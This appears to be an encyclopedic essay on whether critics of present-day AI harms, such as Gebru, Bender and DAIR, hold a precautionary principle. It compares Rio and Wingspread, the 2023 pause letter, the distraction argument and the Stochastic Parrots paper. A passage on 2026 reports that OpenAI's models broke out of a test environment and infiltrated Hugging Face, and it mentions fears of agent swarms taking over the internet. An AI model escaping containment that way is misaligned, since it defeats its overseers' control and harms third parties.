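# Precautionary arguments from critics of present-day AI harms

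## What a precautionary principle says and who the critics are

A precautionary principle is a rule for acting on a possible harm before anyone has proved it will happen. Under mild versions, unfinished science is not an excuse for delay. Stronger versions require protective action even without proof. Lawyers and treaty drafters developed the idea for pollution and toxic chemicals, and people now make similar arguments about artificial intelligence (AI).

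Some people who call for precaution with AI fear a disaster without precedent, such as humanity losing control of a very capable machine. The critics covered here start from harms that AI systems already cause, such as when a face-matching program points the police to an innocent man or a scoring program cuts off a family's benefits. They mostly reject speculation about catastrophe as a reason to act. Yet they also ask for bans, studies of a system before anyone uses it, or a duty on companies to show that a product does no harm. Environmental law has long counted such measures as precaution. Whether this means the critics hold a precautionary principle depends on what such a principle contains.

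### The four parts

The term "precautionary principle" translates the German *Vorsorgeprinzip*, from the environmental law of the 1970s. The legal scholar Trouwborst, in *Prevention, Precaution, Logic and Law*, dates its arrival among governments to a 1987 conference on the North Sea. Within five years nearly all states had accepted it, and by 2009 he could find it in more than sixty treaties. Much of this support came from regret over earlier failures to act. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that regulators often disregarded the danger of asbestos because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease, and that when the proof came, it was often too late to prevent severe damage.

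Most versions of the precautionary principle share three elements: a harm, some uncertainty about it, and an action to take. Some versions also assign the burden of proof, which is treated here as a fourth part because so much of the argument over AI is about it. The feared harm is whatever might happen, together with how bad it must be before the rule applies. The evidence threshold is how well supported the fear must be before the rule calls for action. The burden of proof is what must be shown, safety or harm, and which side must show it. The remedy is the step to take, which can be as light as further research or a warning label, or as heavy as a moratorium (a halt that ends when a date passes or a condition is met) or a ban, which has no built-in end.

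The economist Alan Randall summarizes the core of the principle as follows: given evidence stronger than E that an activity poses a threat worse than T, apply a remedy more potent than R. This requires nothing specific until E, T and R are given values, and those values depend on one another. Randall would accept weaker evidence for a remedy that also produces knowledge, such as a closely monitored trial. The philosopher Daniel Steel adds two checks. A version of the principle must not rule out the precaution it recommends, as it would if banning a pesticide threatened a famine as grave as the poisoning the ban was meant to prevent. Among the precautions that pass, officials should choose the least costly.

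The strength of evidence needed to justify precaution has to vary from case to case, as the medical statistician Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1965. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?* revives his argument. Bradford Hill would restrict a drug for morning sickness on slight evidence, since little harm would follow if the suspicion were wrong. He would replace a suspect oil in a workplace on fair evidence, but he would want very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or a household fuel they like. European courts have since had to decide how plausible a suspicion must be, and the agency, an EU body, offers a rough scale. It places "beyond all reasonable doubt" at a probability of 90 to 99 per cent, "reasonable grounds for concern" at 33 to 65, and a "scientific suspicion of risk" at 10 to 33.

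Sweden's 1973 chemicals law shows why the evidence threshold and the burden of proof need separate treatment, and why calling a law "precautionary" is not enough to describe it. Regulators had the initial burden, but they only had to show a scientific suspicion that a substance was dangerous. The burden then passed to the manufacturer, who had to show beyond reasonable doubt that the substance was safe.

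### Rio and Wingspread

Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992) is one of the two usual reference points for the precautionary principle. The states at Rio agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage" to the environment, "lack of full scientific certainty" is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures.

Principle 15 rules out a demand for complete certainty but does not set a lower level of evidence that would be enough. An official can still decline to act because the threat is far-fetched or the remedy costs too much. The principle also does not assign the burden of proof, so the burden stays where ordinary law puts it, which is generally on whoever wants the restriction. On one common reading, Principle 15 rules out a single bad argument for inaction and leaves the rest of the decision alone. The declaration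 does not bind states, and it refers to a precautionary "approach", the term that American policymakers prefer to "principle". The lawyer Nicolas de Sadeleer explains this preference in *The principles of prevention and precaution in international law* and considers the dispute over the word merely semantic.

Six years later the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, brought 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists to Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. Their statement, printed in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), goes further on nearly every point. The principle applies to any threat of harm to health or the environment, serious or not. Precautionary measures "should be taken" even if some causal links are not fully proven. The burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than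 the public". The participants also wanted an open and democratic process that includes the people who may be affected.

| Part | Rio, Principle 15 | Wingspread statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feared harm | Serious or irreversible damage to the environment | Any threat of harm to human health or the environment |
| Evidence threshold | Less than full certainty; no minimum | Less than full proof of cause and effect; no minimum |
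| Burden of proof | No rule | On the proponent of the activity |
| Remedy | Cost-effective measures, which uncertainty alone may not delay | Precautionary measures, after a look at all alternatives, including no action |

The participants wanted to move the burden of proof because, they argued, risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis give new products the benefit of the doubt and leave victims to prove what caused any damage. Opponents replied that nobody can prove a thing safe, so the rule would halt all progress, but this misreads the demand. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the proponent must show safety up to some threshold, instead of an opponent having to show harm up to some threshold. The dispute is then over where to set the threshold, and a strict enough one would bring back the opponents' worry.

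Moving the burden of proof also changes who looks for evidence, because a company has a reason to study its product if it must show safety, and a reason not to if it may sell until somebody else proves harm. According to the European Environment Agency, the makers of leaded petrol held a near monopoly on research into its effects for half a century after 1925, and regulators had little other evidence. Some lawyers propose sharing the burden, so that whoever wants a restriction provides some evidence of a serious threat and whoever wants to proceed provides specified information about the activity.

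Writers usually call Rio's version weak and Wingspread's strong. The labels are useful, but a version can be weak in one part and strong in another, so any two versions need to be compared part by part. In Trouwborst's summary of international law, the principle applies only to serious or irreversible harm and requires reasonable grounds for concern, both of which sound weak. But where those conditions hold, states *must* take effective and proportional action, which is stronger than anything at Rio. The 1992 convention on the North-East Atlantic also requires reasonable grounds for concern, but it doesn't require the harm to be serious.

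### False alarms and missed harms

A safety decision can err by restricting something safe, which is a false alarm, or by allowing something that injures people, which is a missed harm. A virus scanner, for example, may block a harmless program or let a malicious one pass. Making the scanner stricter reduces missed viruses but increases false alarms, unless it also gets better at telling malicious programs from harmless ones.

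Scientists ordinarily try harder to avoid false alarms than to avoid missing real effects, because a false claim that enters the body of knowledge distorts later work. Several philosophers hold that regulators should do the opposite, since treating a dangerous substance as safe can be disastrous. The environmental justice movement took up the question of how to weigh the two errors and who bears the consequences of each.

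Opponents of precaution say that it leads to false alarms. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*. They collected 88 cases that various authors had presented as needless regulation and checked each against the scientific reviews. They found that four were false alarms: the American response to swine flu in 1976, and regulation concerning saccharin, food irradiation and a maize blight. About a third of the 88 were real risks, and the science on another third was unsettled.

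The result counts against the idea that regulators constantly raise false alarms, but the method favours precaution. A case qualified as a false alarm only if the authorities had acted and scientists later had "high confidence", at least 67 per cent, that the danger was absent. Some of the third of cases that remain unsettled may yet prove to be false alarms. The 88 cases also came from a search for published complaints, so they can't show how often precautionary rules are mistaken in general. False alarms can also do harm, as the swine flu response did when it led to some deaths.

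A larger drawback of precaution may be the benefits it prevents. The OECD's *The PP and innovation* (PP stands for precautionary principle) describes a hypothetical regulator who has today's knowledge of climate science and receives the first application to run a steam engine. The possible warming looks unacceptable, but a refusal would also prevent the industrial growth that lifted much of humanity out of scarcity. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, concludes that the regulator should have options besides yes and no. It could license the engine with periodic reviews, or begin with small pilots, and change the rules as evidence came in. This approach is reasonable where harm builds up slowly and officials can reverse course, but it helps much less where the first failure is already severe.

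### Prevention and precaution

Environmental lawyers distinguish precaution from prevention, which is action against a harm whose cause is already established. De Sadeleer bases the distinction on certainty. Prevention deals with known and calculable risks, while precaution requires only grounds to suspect a risk. The European Environment Agency gives asbestos as an example of prevention, because it treats the danger as known from 1930 and so counts any later reduction in exposure to the dust as preventive. Its example of precaution is the European Union's 1999 ban on antibiotics in animal feed. From 1965 scientists thought the antibiotics were likely to encourage resistant bacteria, but they could not say how likely. The same hazard can call for precaution at first and prevention later. Governments could have acted against smoking as a precaution in the 1950s and 1960s, but by the 1990s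 the harm was beyond doubt, so any action was prevention.

Trouwborst disputes the legal distinction between precaution and prevention. He reads the precautionary principle as calling for early action whether or not there is uncertainty, so that it has absorbed the preventative principle. But he still distinguishes precautionary from preventative reasoning, and the reasoning is what matters in judging the AI critics. If they are only asking governments to stop harms with established causes, they may not need a precautionary principle.

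Their cases tend to fall on the line. Suppose a city is about to buy a face-matching system for its police. Such systems have already contributed to wrongful arrests, which are documented harms, meaning recorded injuries to identifiable people. This product has no record yet in this city. A ban would rest on established facts about the type of system and an inference about the new example. Environmental regulators make that kind of inference too, and the agency includes "analogous evidence from known hazards" among the features that may justify precaution. Harm-based precaution is a fitting name for precaution prompted by documented harms or by harms closely resembling them.

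Catastrophe-based precaution has a different trigger, a possible disaster without precedent, such as loss of control over AI. Philosophers have built versions of the principle for disasters of that size. The best known, by Stephen Gardiner, borrows a decision rule called maximin, which tells a person to pick the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Used without limits, the rule gives odd advice. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin picks the first, because 6 beats 5, even when the 15 is nearly certain. Gardiner therefore confines it to cases that meet four conditions:

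- nobody can estimate the likelihoods with any confidence;
- people care little for gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees;
- the rejected options could end unacceptably;
- the outcomes under discussion are realistic.

Because of the fourth condition, someone can accept all of Gardiner's rule and still refuse to apply it to runaway AI, on the ground that nobody has shown the scenario to be realistic. People who disagree bitterly about AI catastrophe might therefore agree about precaution.

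### The critics

The critics are a handful of well-known scholars and several organisations. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until 2020, founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR). Meredith Whittaker, another former Google employee and later president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, co-founded the AI Now Institute, which works on policy. Joy Buolamwini founded the Algorithmic Justice League and is best known for an audit showing how badly commercial face-analysis programs performed on darker-skinned women. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, wrote with Gebru and others an influential critique of large language models, systems trained to predict text that can then generate it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), in Washington, sues companies and agencies and files complaints with regulators.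 Data & Society, in New York, studies the social effects of automated systems.

These critics start with people whom a system has already hurt or plausibly will hurt soon, often people who are poor, Black or under police scrutiny, and ask who built the system and who gains from it. They put little trust in a developer's own assurances. Their approaches otherwise differ. EPIC's lawyers can win a case under an existing statute without settling anything about precaution, and their work doesn't depend on whether a future machine might escape control. Gebru, Bender and two co-authors, by contrast, directly attacked the catastrophe argument in a 2023 statement against an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. Some critics want certain uses banned outright, and others would allow them after an assessment of the likely effects.

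In a Gulf Times essay, the policy scholar Maciej Kuziemski divided the field into "singularitarians", who worry about threats to humanity's existence, and "presentists", who work on fairness, accountability and transparency. He found neither side's research convincing and proposed following the precautionary principle anyway, partly because it would shift responsibility to the makers of algorithms. His evidence against the presentists was a comparison of 19 studies whose forecasts of jobs lost to automation ranged from 1.8 million to 2 billion. Those forecasts don't address the critics' main claim, that much of the harm they describe has already happened.

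The critics' position could be a rival precautionary principle, with its own view of which harms count and who must prove what. It could be the same principle that the catastrophe camp uses, but with a higher evidence threshold, which recorded injuries meet and runaway machines do not. Or it could be only prevention and the enforcement of existing law, called precaution. Four questions, one for each part of the principle, help to tell these apart in a given case: what harm do the critics fear, how much evidence do they require, who must prove what, and what do they want done? If the critics and the catastrophe camp differ only in how much evidence they require, they share a principle. If the critics' evidence already establishes the cause of the harm in the system they want restricted, they are asking for prevention.

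## The DAIR statement against the 2023 pause letter

On 28 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which works to reduce the risk of large-scale catastrophe, published an open letter asking for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Three days later Gebru, Bender and two co-authors replied on the website of DAIR, Gebru's institute. Their reply was hostile, although both groups wanted governments to restrain the same companies.

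### What the signatories wanted

Daily Nous, a philosophy blog, reproduces the letter in full in *A Petition to Pause Training of AI Systems*. The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest language model, for at least six months. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Other AI research could continue. During the pause, the laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, and outside auditors would check that companies followed them. The protocols were meant to ensure that any system following them was "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

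The signatories feared a flood of propaganda, the automation of all jobs, and machine minds that might replace people or take control of civilisation. They wanted developers to build powerful systems only when they had good reason to be confident that the risks were manageable, and to be more confident where the possible effects were larger. Like Bradford Hill, the signatories thought the evidence required should depend on the stakes, but they wanted evidence of safety rather than evidence of harm.

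The pause letter bases its case for precaution on the risk of catastrophe and places a heavy burden of proof on developers. Sweden's 1973 chemicals law held manufacturers to the same standard, but only after regulators had raised a suspicion about a particular substance. The letter's signatories instead relied on research into AI in general and on the claim that nobody, including the developers, could understand, predict or reliably control the newest systems.

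### The reply, clause by clause

DAIR (2023) opened by attributing the harms of AI to "the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems". Gebru and her co-authors agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real media, and noted that they had proposed these themselves in their 2021 paper on large language models. But they objected that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations.

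They listed three ongoing harms that, in their view, the letter did not address:

- companies exploit workers and take data on a massive scale to make products that enrich a few firms;
- synthetic media is spreading explosively, which reproduces oppression and endangers public information;
- power is collecting in a few hands, which worsens inequality.

The claim that the letter addressed none of these harms is an overstatement. The signatories asked whether machines should flood the public with propaganda, called for watermarking, and objected to leaving such decisions to "unelected tech leaders". They wrote nothing about the workers or the data.

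The three also differ in how clearly they count as documented harms. DAIR mentions workers with post-traumatic stress from filtering these systems' outputs, and artists whose work companies took. Those people can be named and their injuries recorded. Damage to the "information ecosystem" is harder to trace to particular victims, and the claim that concentrated power worsens inequality needs a causal argument that the short statement doesn't give.

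Gebru and her co-authors also criticised longtermism, the view that shaping the far future is a leading moral priority, as a dangerous ideology that ignores actual harms. They linked the Future of Life Institute, which published the letter, to a vision of enhanced "posthumans" who colonise space and create trillions of digital people. This criticism applies more to the institute than to the letter, since a signatory could worry about propaganda, jobs or losing control of a machine within a decade without having any opinion about the far future. But there is a real worry behind it, because someone who counts trillions of possible future people can rate even a tiny chance of extinction above any injury to people now alive.

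Gebru and her co-authors also objected to the letter's language. They argued that phrases like "powerful digital minds" make people trust a chatbot's output too readily and direct blame towards the machine, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." In a footnote, they objected that the letter described eugenics as only "potentially catastrophic", although it has done real harm since the nineteenth century.

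The DAIR statement mainly called for regulation that enforces transparency. It said people should always know when they are looking at synthetic media, and organisations that build AI systems should have to document and disclose their training data and model architectures (the design of the network). This duty would apply to every builder, whether or not its product had hurt anyone. It would also let outsiders look for evidence of harm, since an AI company that keeps its training data secret has much the same advantage over its critics as the makers of leaded petrol had.

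The DAIR statement would make companies answer for harm once their products are in use, but it doesn't require proof of safety before release, the stronger rule that some critics want. It puts on companies the "onus of creating tools that are safe to use", which sounds like the Wingspread rule on the burden of proof, but it then explains this onus as builders being accountable for what their products put out. A company could release a poorly tested model and comply, provided it then took responsibility for the results.

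Like the Wingspread participants, Gebru and her co-authors wanted the people affected to have a say in the decisions, including immigrants facing "digital border walls", gig workers and artists. They didn't want the decisions left to academics either, because they considered many academics financially dependent on Silicon Valley.

The DAIR statement did not ask for a halt, and its last paragraphs help explain why. It denied that the race to build larger systems was a fixed path on which "our only choice is how fast to run". It called for regulation to change the direction of development, while a pause would change its speed. It also left out two measures that other critics rely on: a study of a system's likely effects before anyone uses it, and the enforcement of existing law.

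### The two texts under the four questions

| Question | Pause letter | DAIR statement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What harm? | Propaganda, lost jobs, loss of control over civilisation | Exploited workers and taken data, synthetic media, concentrated power |
| How much evidence? | General research, and the fact that nobody can predict or control the systems | Harm that is already happening |
| Who must prove what? | Developers must show safety beyond a reasonable doubt | No proof of safety before release; builders answer for outputs |
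| What is to be done? | Six-month pause on the largest training runs, then audits, new regulators and liability | Disclosure of data and architecture, labels on synthetic media, protection of workers |

The pause letter is more precautionary than the DAIR statement in both its burden of proof and its remedy. DAIR asked for lighter measures and had better evidence for them. Only the disclosure duty clearly applies to companies whose products have no record of harm, so the statement is a mild case of harm-based precaution.

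Gebru and her co-authors argued that warnings about runaway AI do damage by drawing attention away from people who need help now. Even a well-supported warning could have that effect, so the two sides don't differ only in how much evidence they require, as words such as "hypothetical" and "imaginary" might suggest. Better evidence of runaway AI might therefore not be enough for DAIR to join the call for a pause.

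### The distraction argument

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, set out the argument in steps. They drew it from press articles and blog posts, including a report of Gebru's remarks at a conference in June 2023. Slightly shortened, it runs:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment; it lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation; it lets companies frame the discussion around future risks; and it leads politicians to write laws for future systems.
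2. If it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.
3. So it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today.

The argument is valid, so the dispute is over whether its premises are true. Swoboda and colleagues found most of them poorly supported. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from its 2022 level, to 25.2 billion dollars, but they attributed this more to the success of ChatGPT than to talk of extinction. Executives are prominent in policy debates in many industries, and those in tobacco and energy usually played risks down. On legislation, they pointed to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems but vetoed the one aimed at catastrophic risk.

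Swoboda and colleagues also rejected the second premise as a general rule, because attention to one risk need not come at the expense of another. They relied on a 2023 analysis by Grunewald, who found that Google searches related to AI ethics had held steady or grown while interest in existential risk was rising, and that organisations working on AI ethics still received funding. This is the most direct evidence in their paper, but it is limited. Interest in present harms might have grown faster without the attention to existential risk, and search figures measure what people look up, which may differ from what legislators and enforcement agencies spend their time on. Swoboda and colleagues conceded that there may be some trade-offs. For instance, a regulator worried about bias might want companies to clean their training data, while one worried about extinction might consider that a waste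 of effort.

Risto Uuk, a co-author of the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Readers can check the reasoning, but a group with no stake might have chosen a stronger version of the argument to test. The paper's reconstruction of the argument leaves out DAIR's claim that talk of digital minds moves blame from the builders to the machine. That shift could happen even if newspapers gave equal space to both kinds of risk.

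Even if talk of extinction does take attention from present harms, that is a reason to talk about extinction less only if present harms deserve the attention more. Gebru and her co-authors argued that they do by calling the catastrophe imaginary, so their argument depends on how plausible the catastrophe is. Meredith Whittaker gave a different reason. In remarks quoted in Doug Belshaw's archive, under the title *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*, she said that AI systems already threaten the existence of low-wage workers, Black people, disabled people and others, and that waiting for a threat that also reaches "the most privileged person in the entire world" implies that the earlier threats didn't matter. Her reason would still hold if runaway AI turned out to be fairly likely, because it concerns whose danger counts as an emergency.

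### After the companies asked for a slowdown

In 2023 most leaders of the largest AI companies were not asking for a slowdown, but by the autumn of 2026 several of them were. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers store and share code. In September the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". A few days later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk agreed with him, according to AFP's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026).

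Swoboda and colleagues' 2025 analysis found only limited evidence that companies frame public debate around future risks, but after September 2026 the evidence was plentiful. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press, for *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026), that the companies were more comfortable discussing unproven threats than data centres, mass surveillance or the use of AI in war. She pointed out that military AI already helps to kill people. She was describing a motive and an opportunity, but her remarks don't show whether the public or Congress paid less attention to those subjects.

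Bender restated her position in May, before the companies' September appeals. In remarks to the BBC quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She thought companies were telling the public to "look over here" and ignore environmental destruction and the exploitation of labour. By the autumn she had turned to the press. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes her complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle", in which reporters treat people who build AI as the authorities on its dangers.

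In an October interview, which Democracy Now! summarised in *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026), Gebru argued that Musk, Altman and Amodei were marketing "faulty, unreliable systems" as superintelligent while lobbying for "self-policing and self-regulation". She said they wanted to avoid being "liable through existing laws". She called this regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

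Her reference to existing laws is a change from the 2023 statement, in which DAIR asked only for new regulation. Environmental damage was not among the three harms DAIR named then, but Bender stressed it in May 2026, and so did Gebru in a podcast interview with the journalist Gil Duran. Duran (2026), introducing *The real danger of AI (w/ Timnit Gebru)*, reports Gebru's view that the data centres aren't really necessary.

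In the fullest reply, *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2026) argues that the warnings cannot be a commercial trick, because people with nothing to sell give the same ones. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. Over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10 per cent or more. Some people also risked losing money by speaking out. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although the refusal could have cost him two million dollars in shares. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before either OpenAI or Anthropic existed, and in 2017 he hoped that rival laboratories could be made to cooperate.

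This is strong evidence against the idea that executives invented the danger to sell chatbots. It doesn't show that the danger is real, since researchers can share a mistaken opinion, and Bender would dispute that skill in building AI makes someone an expert on extinction. It also does little to answer the distraction argument, because a warning takes up the same amount of news coverage whether or not it is sincere.

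Alexander's reply to the capture charge has a similar gap. He describes capture as a plan to have the government trust a few well-connected companies and ban everyone else. Gebru's complaint was that companies want to write their own rules instead of answering to courts, and a chief executive who truly fears extinction might want that too.

The companies' proposals give Gebru some support. One part of Amodei's three-part plan would have the US government waive antitrust law so that AI companies could agree on safety standards (Associated Press, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down*, 2026). Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection and competition agency, attacked the idea in *Slippery slop*. She compares it with Meta's self-governance programmes from 2018 onwards, which she thinks the company designed mainly to keep regulators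 away. But the same chief executives have said publicly that advanced models need regulation and independent testing before release, and Anthropic says it has asked for regulation for several years. OpenAI has paused training of its most advanced models, which is a large sacrifice for a company that only wants publicity. This record fits a company that accepts outside checks but wants a large part in designing them, which is a milder form of capture than Gebru described.

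A person can accept the charge of regulatory capture without accepting the distraction argument. Evan Greer, who directs the digital rights group Fight for the Future, told Common Dreams, for *Advocates Say Last Thing That Should Be Allowed*, that the executives' warnings should be heeded and that Congress should act, but without taking instructions from the industry. Greer's position avoids the weakest part of the critics' case because it does not depend on showing that talk of catastrophe crowds out other concerns.

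The Hugging Face break-in is awkward for both camps because it is a recorded harm to an identifiable company and also the kind of event that people who fear runaway AI had predicted. In response, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months a similar swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the entire internet. *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), a Los Angeles Times column, blamed the people in charge, who had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped watching. Khan wanted state and federal enforcers to hold AI executives accountable immediately. Her demand follows from DAIR's 2023 sentence about builders and their products and does not depend on predicting what the next swarm might do.

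## The 2021 case against ever-larger language models

Gebru and Bender had made many of their complaints two years before the pause letter, in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021). The paper surveyed existing research and reported no new experiments. Developers kept building bigger language models because bigger ones scored better on tests. Google's BERT had 340 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 2019, OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion a year later, and Google's Switch-C had more than 1.5 trillion by early 2021. Bender and colleagues argued that this growth had costs and dangers that researchers should weigh before building.

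### Energy and money

Bender and colleagues began their argument with environmental harm, using figures from other researchers. In 2019 Emma Strubell and two co-authors had estimated that one architecture search, in which a computer tries many model designs and keeps the best, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide. An average person causes about 5 tonnes a year. Strubell's group also estimated that using such a search to raise an English-to-German translation score by 0.1 BLEU points, a measure of how closely machine translations match human ones, cost 150,000 dollars in computing. Bender and colleagues added that the computing power behind the largest models had grown 300,000-fold in six years, a figure from a 2018 OpenAI post that Dario Amodei co-wrote.

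"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" concluded that the expense of building ever-larger language models shuts poorer researchers out of the field. It also made an argument about environmental racism, that the people climate change hits first gain least from models that work best in English.

The 284-tonne figure was wrong. In April 2021, a month after the paper came out, Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues reported in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* that Google had compared designs on a small stand-in task and scaled up only the best ones. Strubell's group had assumed that every trial ran at full size, which made their estimate 18.7 times too high for an average organisation. Google's efficient chips and data centres reduced the actual emissions further, to 3.2 tonnes, about one eighty-eighth of the estimate. A laboratory also does not repeat such a search for every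 model. Google reused the design it found, which saved 48.5 tonnes in training a single chatbot. The 150,000-dollar figure concerns the same kind of search, so it is probably too high as well.

Seven of the nine people who made this correction worked at Google, but their results did not all favour large models. They estimated that training GPT-3 emitted 552 tonnes, nearly twice the disputed figure. They also found that the number of parameters is a poor guide to emissions. Google's GShard-600B had more than three times as many parameters as GPT-3, yet its training emitted only about 4 tonnes, partly because the model uses a small fraction of its network for each word. This weakens the claim by Bender and colleagues that environmental impact grows with model size, but not their advice to assess that impact beforehand.

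Patterson and colleagues endorsed much of that advice. They wanted developers to measure and publish their energy use because outsiders can rarely reconstruct it afterwards, as Strubell's mistake showed. The correction spread slowly. Bender (2022), in slides also titled *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, still gave 284 tonnes, but described it as the emissions of a "training procedure" and did not mention a search.

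Researchers have since disagreed about where emissions are heading. *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022) predicted an eventual decline. *Counting Carbon* (2023) covered 95 models over nine years and found no consistent rise within individual tasks, but *The Environmental Impacts of Language Model Training Keep Rising* (2025) found that efficiency measures had not stopped the growth. All three papers concern training, but running a model for its users may take more energy in the long run, as Bender and colleagues pointed out.

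### Too much data to document

A bigger model needs more text, and developers get most of it from the web. Bender and colleagues argued that a huge collection can still be narrow. OpenAI had built GPT-2's training data from pages that Reddit users linked to, and 67 per cent of American Reddit users were men. Filtering can narrow a collection further. The makers of one large dataset removed every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex. This probably also removed pages that gay and transgender people had written for one another.

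Models pick up the biases in their training data, and testing them afterwards catches only some of the problems. The software that rates text as abusive makes mistakes, such as giving worse ratings to sentences that merely name a marginalised group. Testers also have to know in advance which groups a model might insult, and these groups vary between countries.

Documenting a dataset would let people look for the source of a problem and hold someone responsible for it. Bender and colleagues wrote that developers incur "documentation debt" when a dataset is undocumented and too large to document later. They proposed that developers budget for documentation from the start and "only collect as much data as can be thoroughly documented within that budget."

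The paper's stopping rule is precautionary. A developer who cannot describe the data has to stop collecting it, even before anyone has trained a model and without evidence that the particular dataset is harmful. The rule is justified by general evidence that earlier models had learned stereotypes from web text. It places the burden on the developer, who must describe the data but does not have to prove it safe.

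The rule sets no fixed limit on size, so a rich company may collect more data if it hires more people to document it. Nobody outside the project decides what counts as "thoroughly", so the people who want the data judge their own documentation. Thorough documentation makes bias easier to find but doesn't remove it. A false alarm under this rule would be a useful model that nobody built because its data was too large to document.

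Bender and colleagues seem to have softened their wording before publication. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) quotes a draft in which they called any method that relies on datasets too large to document "inherently risky". In the published version they wrote only that larger datasets risk documentation debt.

### Misdirected research and unaccountable text

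Bender and colleagues also argued that researchers were wasting effort on large language models. About a quarter of the papers they sampled from three leading language technology conferences cited BERT. Much of this work went into beating tests of language understanding, but they thought the scores meant little because models had passed some of the tests by exploiting accidental cues in the questions. Meanwhile, researchers spent less time on systems that might capture meaning, or on methods that work with small datasets. Most of the world's languages have too little text online for any other kind of method.

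*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* takes its title from its argument about generated text. Readers are used to text that somebody meant, so they look for an intention behind any fluent passage. Bender and colleagues argue that a language model has no intention and stitches together sequences of words according to how often they occur together, "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot" (stochastic means governed by chance). As a result, readers trust text that has no accountable author.

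"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?" listed several harms that large language models could cause. A model may repeat slurs to the people they target. Extremists could use one to fill message boards with fake supporters, and two researchers had already shown that GPT-3 could write like a conspiracy theorist. Other researchers had extracted personal information from a model's training data and found that larger models leaked more of it.

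The clearest documented harm in "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" happened in 2017, when Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man because Facebook's translation software had translated his "good morning" as "attack them". That software was older than the models the paper criticises, so the case supports its argument only by analogy, though environmental regulators do accept such analogies.

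### Advice to researchers

Bender and colleagues wanted the people who build language models to estimate the financial and environmental costs before choosing a project, and to use two planning methods. In a pre-mortem, a team imagines that its project has failed and works backwards to identify possible causes. In value-sensitive design, developers identify the people a system will affect, including those who will never use it, and work out with them which values it should protect. Both methods work best early, while researchers are still willing to change course.

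"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" considers what people might lose if the field stopped building bigger models, such as better speech recognition to caption audio for deaf people. It suggests that researchers might find other ways to improve captions, or could keep large models for that purpose and watermark any text the models generate.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" makes its strictest demand at the end, where it calls work on imitating human behaviour a "bright line" and says researchers need to understand its effects on society in order to block foreseeable harm. It does not say who would enforce this. The paper does not call for a legal halt or any particular law, and it raises regulation only by asking whether policy could effectively control how people use the models.

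Some readers took the paper as a case for refusing the models. A humanities scholar writing in Startwords asked whether they were "simply too big", and too compromised, for her field to accept. *Stochastic Parrots*, an article in the London Review of Books, described the paper as a call for more ethical working habits. The paper's own history supports the article's doubt that these could spread while large, ruthless corporations dominated the field.

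### The dispute at Google

Five of the paper's seven authors worked at Google. According to Bender, they cleared it through the company's approval process before submitting it to a conference in October 2020. In late November Google asked Gebru to retract the paper or remove the names of its employees. She asked what the company objected to, and Bender says Google fired her on 2 December. Gebru says she told the company that she would not retract the paper without further discussion, and that if there was none she would resign after an appropriate time. Google accepted her resignation immediately and cut off her email, Data Center Dynamics reported.

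Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI division, gave a different account in an email to staff. He wrote that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication" because it ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. He also wrote that Gebru had said she would resign unless Google met certain conditions, which it would not do. He added that the reviewers had received the paper one day before the deadline, when the standard was two weeks, according to Columbia Journalism Review.

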